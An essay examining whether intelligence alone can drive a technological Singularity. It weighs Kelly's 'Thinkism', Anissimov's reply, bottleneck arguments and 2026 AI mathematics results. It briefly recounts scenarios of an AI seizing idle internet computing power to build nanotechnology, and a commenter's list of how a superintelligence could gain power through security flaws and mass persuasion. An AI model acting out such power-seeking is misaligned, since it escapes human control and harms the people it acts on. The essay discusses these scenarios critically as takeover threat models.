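# Is the Singularity Overrated? Intelligence, Resources, Time and Luck as Limits on Technological Progress

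## What does the Singularity prediction claim, and what do its critics deny?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow or foresee. Those who expect it argue that machines will think better than people and build even better machines, and that science, industry and daily life will then change at a matching speed. Critics have long answered that, besides thought, progress requires money for equipment, experiments, time to wait for the results and, fairly often, luck.

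### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in the 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That phrase is now the usual name for an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which each system helps to build a better one sooner. Good also expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", but the reasoning about machine design does not establish this.

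Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the name "Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", a change that might come "in the blink of an eye". Vinge based the argument on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge thought that minds able to run such trials at much higher speed would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. These minds could be computers, networks, people wired to computers or biologically improved people, so long as they exceeded human intelligence.

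The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" that human life changes irreversibly. For Kurzweil the driving force is a long exponential trend in technology, and the end state is a merger of people with their machines. Kurzweil was also more careful about speed than many readers remember: growth rates would look vertical to an ordinary human but would stay finite, and exponential growth "is not instantaneous". (All three writers gave dates as well.)

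The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that the bold versions of these forecasts contradict one another. Extending today's smooth curves to the end of the century means predicting a world that, on Vinge's view, nobody can predict, and a runaway loop of the kind Good described would break the curves. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, found the word used for three things: ever-faster change with unpredictable results, Good's self-improvement loop, and a literal rise of speed and intelligence to infinity. Hardly anyone defends the last. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether any researcher who works with equations for such a rise believes that the infinity will really happen.

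The confusion persisted into 2026, when several heads of AI companies announced that the Singularity had arrived. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the world was in it, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, meant that AI had started to speed up science as a whole (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). Altman's written claim was narrower. In a 2025 essay, he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and denied that AI systems were rewriting themselves unaided, according to the journalist Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

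### Three claims in one

It helps to take the prediction apart. It contains at least these claims:

- Surpassing: machines will outdo people at intellectual work.
- Feedback: their improvement will feed on itself, so that each generation brings the next one sooner or makes it better by a wider margin.
- Transformation: technology and society will then change very fast.

Chess is a small real case of a machine surpassing humans without the further changes that the Singularity prediction expects. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it did not go on to design its own successor, and the world economy carried on much as before.

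Even if a machine surpassed people at everything, the feedback from its self-improvement could still die out. Suppose that such a machine redesigns itself and gains 10 points on some scale of ability. Suppose also that good ideas get harder to find, so the next redesign adds 5 points, the one after that 2.5, and so on. The total gain would never reach 20 points, however many times the machine redesigned itself.

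Now suppose instead that the feedback works beautifully and the machine doubles its ability every month. In the first week it designs a drug to prevent heart attacks. To learn whether the drug prevents them, doctors have to give it to thousands of people and watch for five years. By the end of the trial the machine is unimaginably cleverer than it was at the start, and the drug still reaches patients in year five. (Unless the machine finds some quicker way to test it, which is a large part of what believers and sceptics argue about.)

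Chalmers's careful statement of the argument also leaves open how soon superintelligence would produce a cure or a power station. He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI that beats the cleverest person, and then to superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument requires only that each step happen "within decades". Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

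### What the critics deny

Some philosophers deny that machines will surpass human intelligence, because they think no computer can do what a brain does. Supporters of the objection from resources, time and luck can grant machines any amount of intelligence and still question how much it could accomplish.

The meaning of "intelligence" therefore matters, and as Ord notes, there is no generally agreed definition. A workable definition for this argument is skill at picking good hypotheses, designs and plans from the available information, which is separate from thinking quickly or having laboratories. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a related definition from Yudkowsky, in which intelligence is the power to steer the world towards a goal, divided by the resources used. By that definition, a more intelligent agent can get the same result with fewer resources. So a critic who distinguishes intelligence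 from resources also has to say how little material, how few experiments and how little time even a superb mind could manage with.

The objection comes in very different strengths, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The strongest form of the objection is that extra intelligence is nearly useless. If so, the feedback and transformation claims both fail, since a cleverer machine would be hardly better at building its successor or curing a disease. The surpassing claim could still be true, but it would no longer matter. Critics usually support this objection with examples from human lives. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (Windows on Theory, 2017) endorses the AI researcher François Chollet's point that people who changed the course of history typically needed more than intelligence to do it. That seems right, but it shows that intelligence is insufficient, not that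 it is nearly useless. It also compares humans only with other humans. Vinge's comparison of humans with other animals suggests that a big enough difference in intelligence matters a great deal, although humans also had language, tools and many generations of stored knowledge. In mathematics, where a proof needs little besides thought, the results of 2026 have already refuted this form of the objection.

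A more moderate critic says that intelligence helps, but that bottlenecks cap the speed-up. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result however much of everything else is added. For example, a bakery with one oven does not double its output by hiring a second baker. This criticism applies mainly to transformation, and people who take the Singularity very seriously accept that it might be right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, urges governments to prepare for an explosion. But it accepts that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulation all take time. The same reasoning can apply to feedback, since building a better AI system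 also takes experiments and equipment.

The importance of a cap on scientific progress depends on how high it is. If scarce inputs hold science to twice its present pace, the sceptics are right. But progress capped at fifty times the present pace would still change the world beyond recognition, even though the critics would be correct that a cap exists. This form of the objection therefore needs numerical estimates of the cap in each field before anyone can tell what it rules out.

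The mildest critics deny only that change will be instant. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly accepts that a machine smarter than people is probably possible and would speed up science, but he denies that much would happen on the day, or even in the year, after it appeared. His objection applies only to the most extreme predictions. It is fair against Vinge, who wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, but has little force against Kurzweil, who never promised instant results. It is also compatible with a slow takeoff that remade the economy over fifteen years.

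A writer for Scroll.in argues that self-improvement may take hold only at a level of intelligence well above the human level, in which case people might never be clever enough to build the machine that starts the process. This argument is somewhat weaker now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, but they may never be able to do all of it.

### Resources, time and luck

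"Other inputs" covers limits that behave quite differently.

Technological progress requires resources such as money, energy, materials, laboratory space and, for AI, the computing power ("compute") to train systems, run them and test research ideas. *Intelligence isn't always the limiting factor* (Stewart, 2026) adds food, water, rare earth minerals and reliable observational data. A shortage ends when supply grows, and a more intelligent user can also make the existing supply go further. Stewart concedes this but thinks physics, ecology and social dynamics limit such savings in most cases. Stewart gives no measurements to support this opinion, which may well hold for water but not for compute.

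Time limits progress because some steps must happen one after another. Extra workers or money cannot shorten this serial time unless the procedure changes. For example, ten thousand doctors cannot collect five years of follow-up in one year. Sometimes a different procedure has a shorter wait, and finding it depends partly on intelligence. AI developers face serial time too. Chan and colleagues note that the training run for a new system can take three months or more.

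Luck covers what nobody can choose or foresee. Some of it is ignorance that only a trial can cure, as when a promising molecule turns out to damage the liver. Some unpredictability may be permanent. Stewart cites the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who calculated in the 1960s that no one can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead, because tiny disturbances grow until they ruin the forecast. Stewart suspects similar chaos in politics and financial markets. Such chaos would limit prediction more than engineering, since a town can build a sea wall without knowing the date of the next storm. Chance discovery is different because more attempts bring more lucky breaks, so bad luck there usually means that more resources and time are needed.

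All of these limits apply to the imaginary heart drug. Its trial needs clinics, thousands of volunteers and five years, and the molecule may fail for a reason no one could have worked out beforehand.

How much such limits constrain progress depends partly on how well machines already think, and by December 2026 they think very well in some fields. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems in mathematics. According to Clark, people have used AI to propose solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Clark also describes viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, drugs in human trials that were largely designed by AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's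 share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told reporters that AI still cannot learn continually on the job, comparing it to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day". Chan and colleagues judged in September that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

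## Why did Kevin Kelly argue that intelligence alone solves little?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, published "Thinkism" on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. The essay is short and has little technical detail, but people who expected a fast takeoff took it seriously. The *December 2012 Newsletter* of the Singularity Institute, a research group preparing for an intelligence explosion, ranked it among the most substantive criticisms of that idea by prominent thinkers.

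Kelly criticized a scenario in "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an article by the same institute. In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the idle computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it solves protein folding for artificial proteins, meaning it can predict the shape a chain of amino acids will take. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains, and the proteins arrive by FedEx two days later. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules). Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day.

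### The argument

Kelly thought that the scenario confused intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that thinking hard enough is sufficient to solve problems. He wrote a polemic and not a proof, but his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Curing ageing, building a fusion reactor or discovering how subatomic particles behave requires knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. The existing scientific literature does not contain that knowledge, and thinking about the literature will not produce the missing data. Only experiments will.
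3. Many experiments take "calendar time", because the thing under study sets the pace. Others cannot start until someone has built a large machine.
4. Simulations do not remove the wait, since researchers must check them against the real thing at the real thing's speed.
5. Hard problems take many rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the results of the one before.
6. Therefore a smarter-than-human AI will not solve such problems in the minute, hour, day or year after it appears.

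Kelly's argument requires that rounds of experiments depend on one another, though he only hints at this. If researchers could run every experiment at once, they would wait only as long as the longest one took.

Kelly's best example is ageing. He says nobody will discover by contemplation how a cell ages or how it loses its telomeres (the protective caps on its chromosomes), and nobody can hurry the cell's metabolism. In his particle collider example, the obstacle is equipment more than waiting, since a collider takes years to build but then produces data quickly. Kelly claims that without one, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new. That is too strong, because better theorists could still find things in the old data that everyone had missed, although they would need the collider to test many of their ideas. His fusion example is weaker still. He says no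 AI could study all past experiments on nuclear fission and then produce working fusion in a day. But physicists have decades of data on fusion itself, and the claim would no longer be obvious if the AI had ten years instead of a day.

The FedEx scenario also relies on more than thought, although Kelly treated it as pure thinkism. It includes laboratories, materials and a two-day wait that takes up most of its running time. (The protein-folding step has become less far-fetched now that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of natural proteins.) Its riskiest assumption is that the first batch works, which seldom happens with a new kind of machine. If the device took forty attempts, at two days each plus a few hours of redesign, the AI would need about three months, which is far longer than the scenario allows but still remarkably fast.

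Kelly drew a stronger conclusion than his premises support. He opened by telling readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, and he closed by predicting that it would always seem near and never arrive. His argument about experiments rules out, at most, a Singularity within a year. To rule one out within a lifetime, he would have to estimate how many rounds of experiments the hard problems need and how long each round takes, which he did not do.

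### The fifth assumption

Kelly returned to the subject in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017), which first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and argued that no evidence supported any of them. The first four are that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence, that silicon can house a humanlike mind, and that intelligence can grow without limit. The fifth is thinkism again, the assumption that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

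In 2008, Kelly thought a smarter-than-human AI was probably possible. He later called "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions and no single ranking. His objection to thinkism holds either way, because any mind, however strange or lopsided, still has to wait for biological processes in cells.

The 2017 essay makes a better argument about simulation. Kelly reasoned that a model can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a computer tracking every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. Fast simulations can therefore pick out the most promising options, but only a real test can show whether the missing detail mattered. Kelly is right, but how much this limit matters depends on the question, since most detail is irrelevant to most questions. Engineers design bridges without tracking atoms, for example,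 but researchers on ageing have a less clear idea than engineers do of what they can ignore. A reader commenting on a republished version of the essay from The Technium pointed out that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on such a model is itself a kind of thinking. The reader admitted that no model covers everything.

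In 2008, Kelly had mainly attacked the claim that superhuman AI would quickly transform technology. He later applied the same objection to the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, arguing that inventing new kinds of minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. He is right that AI research is experimental, but its experiments run on computers, so their speed depends on the supply of chips and the length of training runs rather than on metabolism. His argument that research takes calendar time therefore loses its best example, the slow pace of biology, when he applies it to AI.

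### Waiting for niobium

*Against Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes much further than Kelly. It questions whether conceptual thinking, the kind people can put into words, code or mathematics, is often the scarce input. In the essay's example, physicists have a perfect intelligence to analyse their data and run their supply chains. Their next advance might still depend on a shipment of the metal niobium that takes four days to arrive from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If their experiments with it show nothing useful, they must wait until next month for the money to buy more.

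One commenter answered that a planner who can search through more strategies is more likely to find a faster way to get niobium. This is convincing, since the planner might find another supplier, borrow some from a nearby laboratory, or redesign the experiment around a different metal. The argument is less convincing for the five-year trial of the imaginary heart drug.

The essayist's main evidence is historical. The essayist roughly estimates that science in the early twentieth century drew its theorists from a few hundred thousand candidates, mostly well-off European and American men. Today it can draw on billions of people, and the pool is a hundred times larger even after excluding the many held back by poor schooling and discrimination. Yet the essayist thinks physics has stagnated, and that what progress there has been came from big, slow, expensive experiments. Human brains have also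 hardly changed since Aristotle, so the essayist argues that something besides intelligence must explain why the Industrial Revolution did not happen in ancient Athens.

These comparisons suggest that more human-level thinkers will not speed up physics in proportion to their number. But physicists may have made the easiest discoveries first, in which case progress could have slowed even though intelligence was valuable all along. The essayist's evidence also compares humans only with other humans, as does Chollet's point about people who changed history.

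The essayist also points out that internet companies hire for raw intelligence, while firms that profit from science spend most of their hiring budgets on laboratory workers, sales, marketing and trials. A commenter replied that wages depend on supply as well as usefulness, and that universities can pay less than Facebook because plenty of brilliant people want to be professors anyway. The same commenter thought the essayist worried too much about new science, since existing knowledge, combined with AI that could do any job, might bring the whole world up to the living standards of rich countries. That would take few discoveries but an enormous amount of building, so the bottleneck would be production rather than research.

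The most useful comment quantifies the disagreement using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a program can run when engineers speed up only part of it. If a fraction *x* of the work on a problem is something other than thinking, then even infinitely fast thinking cannot speed up the whole by more than a factor of 1/*x*. (The comment mistakenly gives the limit as 1/(1 − *x*).) Suppose a research problem needs six rounds of work, each with four years of thinking and planning and a one-year experiment. The work takes 30 years, including 6 years of experiments, so *x* is one fifth and the greatest possible speed-up is fivefold.

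The commenter added that believers usually answer that people overestimate *x* because they underestimate what really effective thinking can do. The commenter was not much persuaded, and the essayist doubted that anyone could test this yet. But the answer does identify a weakness in the arithmetic, because Amdahl's law treats the rest of the work as fixed, while better thinking might reduce it, for example by cutting the rounds of experiments needed from six to four.

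### Does intelligence bring power?

An AI that needs laboratories, money and permits could try to obtain them from people, but the essayist thinks intelligence would help little with that either. In the essay's example, a king leaves his throne to the bravest and smartest of his ten sons. More than a million of his hundred million subjects are braver and smarter than that son, but only the sons are candidates. Similarly, the essayist argues that an AI that traded shares 20 per cent better than anyone on Wall Street would still lose to a bank trader with billions to invest, inside information and influence over the regulators.

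The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, takes a similar view of individuals. Power comes mostly from authority and trust, which persuade many people to cooperate, and physicists do not run the world. Patel warns against defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, because Stalin would then count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. (The definition that Muehlhauser adopted partly escapes this problem, since it divides results by the resources used, and Stalin had the resources of a whole state.)

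For societies, Patel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that average IQ predicts a country's success much better than an individual's IQ predicts their income. That evidence is shakier than the Trevithick story, because wealth and schooling also raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single AI to outwit the world. A commenter replied that this may be little comfort, since thousands of copies of one system could cooperate on shared goals and combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

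Commenters on *Against Intelligence* argued that intelligence matters more between species than between people. A clever person may lose to a rich one, but no mouse has ever become a chief executive. One commenter quoted Yudkowsky's remark that people talk of intelligence being no match for a gun "as if guns had grown on trees". The essayist replied that a bear three times the size would not necessarily be a better bear, so more of a successful trait need not help. That is a fair warning about evolution, where a bigger brain needs more food, which the animal has to find. But an AI developer can add computing power for as long as customers or investors will pay for it.

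Another commenter listed what a superintelligence could do with only an internet connection: find unknown security flaws, hold millions of persuasive phone calls at once, and do every remote job on Earth. The essayist answered that spam filters and other defences would by then be equally advanced, so the two would cancel out. This reply concedes much of the commenter's point, because if only equally intelligent defences can stop an intelligent attacker, then intelligence is a source of power and whoever has less of it is in trouble.

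Whether an AI can gain power may matter less to the pace of technology than the essayist supposes. An AI that works for a wealthy company does not need to win a throne or beat Goldman Sachs to get niobium for an experiment. Its owners can buy the niobium if the AI shows them that the experiment is likely to be profitable.

### Anissimov's reply

Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's media director, answered Kelly in a blog post, *Think Twice*, in late 2012. He drew two questions from the dispute: how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether anyone can run experiments faster than people are used to.

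On data, Anissimov grants that every conclusion needs some minimum of information, but he thinks the minimum is often lower than it looks. In one study, half the participants recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits of information. A higher intelligence, he suggests, might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. (Inventions that came centuries late, such as the hot-air balloon, are his other evidence that people overlook what is in front of them.)

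The Napoleon example proves less than Anissimov wants, because the participants had seen Napoleon many times before and so needed little from the picture. It shows that a mind with a lot of relevant knowledge can manage with very little new data. Kelly and Anissimov disagree about whether biologists' existing data on ageing are a comparable store of knowledge that a sufficiently intelligent reader could use. The ratio of ten to a thousand is also only an illustration and isn't based on any measurement.

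For experiments, Anissimov proposes four kinds of improvement:

- **Faster experiments.** Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a researcher could drop a diamond grain the size of a cell inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall of one millimetre takes about a hundredth of a second, compared with more than three seconds from the top of the tower. For biology, Anissimov suggests chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run more quickly.
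- **More efficient experiments.** With better sensors, ten cells might reveal what would otherwise take a million.
- **Parallel experiments.** Anissimov describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines.
- **Better-chosen experiments.** A more intelligent researcher would waste fewer trials on questions that do not matter.

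Efficiency mainly saves money and material. Parallel testing gets through more candidates, but if each test lasts a month, running 1,536 at once still takes a month. It shortens a project only where researchers would otherwise have tested candidates one after another. Choosing better what to test can cut the number of rounds, so it is the strongest reply to Kelly and the one that depends most directly on intelligence. Only faster experiments would shorten each test, and they have the least evidence behind them. Dropping a grain is a good substitute for dropping a cannonball because the same simple law governs both. But nobody knows whether a sped-up chemical imitation of a cell would age as a cell does, and researchers would have to compare it with real cells aging at their natural pace to find out.

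Anissimov also questions the goal Kelly chose. Kelly assumed that ending ageing requires fully understanding how cells age, but it might be enough to repair the damage faster than it builds up, much as a mechanic can keep an old car running without knowing the chemistry of rust. An easier goal requires fewer experiments, and finding one takes intelligence. Researchers would still have to show that the repairs worked in living people.

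The post's weakest argument relies on speed of thought. Anissimov calculates that a mind running ten million times faster than a human one would experience, in about two hours, as much time as has passed since the founding of Rome. But a one-year experiment would still take a year, and to that mind it would seem to last ten million. He also suggests that human calendar time would mean no more to a superintelligence than "squirrel time" means to people. But a biologist who studies ageing in squirrels still has to wait for them to grow old, despite being much more intelligent than they are.

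Anissimov is also inconsistent about how much anyone can know. He argues that lesser minds cannot set firm limits on what greater ones will achieve, and that nobody can be confident either way about indefinite lifespans. Later in the same post, he predicts that superintelligences will quickly overcome the difficulties of biology.

### How large a speed-up?

Kelly showed that intelligence alone can't solve problems like ageing, but not that progress would be slow. In the 30-year research problem above, instant thinking leaves six years of experiments. If better choices of experiment then halve the number of rounds, the answer arrives after three years, a tenth of the original time. Kelly's premises all still hold in this case, since thinking alone did not solve the problem, the experiments took calendar time, and no answer came within the first year.

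If the proportions are reversed, each of the six rounds has one year of thinking and a four-year experiment. The problem still takes 30 years, but instant thinking saves only six of them, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Also halving the number of rounds cuts the total to 12 years. Kelly's premises are consistent with both cases, so they don't show which is closer to real research.

In 2008 Kelly wrote that discovery would "hopefully be significantly accelerated". By 2017 he was certain it would be, and he added that AI would remake everything in our lives by the end of the century. Anissimov accepts that science needs experiments and that researchers will have to check their models against the real world. Each man therefore concedes most of what the other was defending. They differ over the size of the speed-up, and neither gives an estimate based on measurement. For ageing, the size of the speed-up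 depends largely on whether researchers can find a sign, visible within months, that a treatment will add decades to a life.

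## What can be worked out without new experiments?

Thought alone goes furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within hours once somebody has written it in a suitable language. Nearly all of the work is thinking, so by Amdahl's law better thinking can speed up the whole enormously, as it did in 2026.

### Mathematics and computer science in 2026

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, most of them by AI systems or by people who relied heavily on AI. Fewer were solved in all the years from 1992 to 2025, with a maximum of four in a single year. The six-month rate was therefore 16 times that of the record year and more than 60 times the 1992–2025 average.

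djbinder found no sign that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine can look for by brute-force search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort that began on 1 September with groups of AI agents working on every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the frictionless solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. About 88 hours after the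 start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found that such a flow can reach infinite speed, in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved a stronger version, with no outside force. On the same day Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean long, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

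Theoretical computer science, which studies how many steps a calculation must take, changed just as quickly. OpenAI's October release of mathematical papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many planning and sorting problems, no fast method can guarantee answers even slightly better than the standard approximations (assuming the much larger conjecture that P does not equal NP). Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a completely new construction (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

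The same week, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplifies and strengthens a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. The new method disproves this by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent saves about 1 per cent of the steps. Saving half of them would require a list with more than 10³⁷⁶ entries, so the result will not make anyone's software faster.

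Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some to come once mathematicians understand the new ideas well enough to use them elsewhere. Few do yet, because the papers all arrived on one day and many are more than a hundred pages long. If people have to absorb a theorem before anyone can build on it, human reading speed limits what mathematics adds to technology. Aaronson notes the alternative of letting AI models understand and apply the results as well.

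### What the thinking cost

The Navier–Stokes agents ran on chips and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short chunks of text that language models write in. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 working years for one person.

Most results cost far less than the Navier–Stokes one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the 372 problems in the October release took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, worth $100 to $1,000. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost about $6.5 million to $13 million. The 372 solved problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed, a success rate of 9 per cent. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the cost per solved problem was nearly eleven times higher, about $1,100 to $11,000. Even the upper figure is no more than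 a few months' pay for a typical mathematician in a rich country.

Limited compute did not stop AI from transforming mathematics, but OpenAI had to take agents off other Millennium problems to concentrate on the most promising one. More agents could not have removed every delay, because the Navier–Stokes group built on the frictionless solution and had to wait for it. The agents also had a stored copy of the internet, which gave them the mathematics that people had published over centuries.

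Views differ on whether this kind of skill carries over to the rest of science. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI says the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Both could be right, because tests differ so much in the time and resources they require. A model practising mathematics can have a proof checked by the next morning, at little cost, and try again. The imaginary heart drug can also be definitely tested, but each attempt takes five years and thousands of patients.

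### Three frames of a falling apple

Outside mathematics, a thinker needs facts about the world, and believers and sceptics disagree about how many. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "That Alien Message" makes the boldest claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Yudkowsky said that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's simpler law, but people often repeat the claim as if the machine would know the theory to be true.

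The claim assumes that human scientists waste most of their data. Yudkowsky imagines a world of very clever people who receive a few pictures from outside their universe, at long intervals, and work out everything each picture implies before the next one arrives. An ideal reasoner would do the same by starting with every possible law of nature, giving simple laws more weight than complicated ones, and adjusting the weights with each new observation. General relativity is short when written in the right mathematics, so it should have a fairly high weight from the start.

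"Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?" (2023), by a physicist who writes as titotal, concludes that it could not. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre. An apple starting from rest falls about 5 millimetres between the first and second frames and about 16 between the second and third. The difference, 11 millimetres, is the only measure of the apple's acceleration in the three frames, and it is accurate to perhaps 10 per cent. The machine would still have to work out how large a pixel is and how long a frame lasts.

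At the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's law by about one part in a billion, which over a fall of 2 centimetres is less than the width of an atom. The two theories therefore predict the same three pictures, as do countless others, including the simple law that things in this picture speed up downwards.

A defender of Yudkowsky can point out that the frames contain much more than the apple. A colour image of a million pixels holds 24 million bits, compared with the 168 bits of the Napoleon portrait that Anissimov described. Light, shadow and the bend in a blade of grass (Yudkowsky's own example) might all hold clues. But most of the image's bits record where the leaves happen to be, and the grass bends just as far under Newton's gravity as under Einstein's, so its bend can't show which theory is right.

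Yudkowsky's careful wording makes the claim defensible but weaker, because thinking of the right theory is much less useful than knowing that it is right. A mind that lists every short theory would have general relativity on its list before it saw the apple. The frames would then contribute almost nothing, and the machine would have no reason to act on that theory rather than on any of the others.

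The thought experiment also differs from the position of a real AI system, which starts with most of what scientists have published. A better question is how many unnoticed answers that record contains, and there have certainly been some. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law allowed. The unexplained part is 43 seconds of arc per century, about the width of a coin seen from a hundred metres away. Einstein's theory of general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's report. A better thinker might have explained it sooner, although Einstein also relied on experiments with light and electricity done after 1859. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov gives Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, as an example of someone seeing what others had missed.

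### Several theories, one set of data

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the available data fit more than one theory. More thought about the same data cannot then show which theory is true. Choosing the simplest one often works, but it can be wrong. Telling the theories apart requires a new observation for which they predict different results.

In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's and agreed with Einstein's earlier work on space and time. Both theories predicted that all objects fall at the same rate, so watching objects fall could not show which was right. Mercury's orbit counted against Nordström's theory, but astronomers could still blame the discrepancy on unseen dust near the Sun. Nordström's theory predicted that starlight passing the Sun would not bend, while Einstein's predicted a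 bend of 1.75 seconds of arc. Astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse to test this, and in 1919 two British expeditions photographed one from Brazil and from an island off West Africa. Their measurements were close to Einstein's figure.

A superintelligence in 1913 could have worked out both theories in an afternoon and named the observation that would decide between them. That would have saved the years physicists spent developing the theories, but it would not have shortened the wait for the eclipse needed to make the observation.

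Physicists who want a quantum theory of gravity are in a similar position today, but they have no upcoming eclipse that could test their theories. The candidates make different predictions mainly at energies far beyond the reach of any collider. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens on the problem without getting a realistic theory, and argues that physics is partly safe from AI because experiments are needed to choose between the possibilities. The argument is sound, but the failed attempt is weak evidence for it. The Navier–Stokes agents used more than 300 times as many tokens, and the researcher failed to find even one realistic candidate, whereas the argument is about having too many to choose from.

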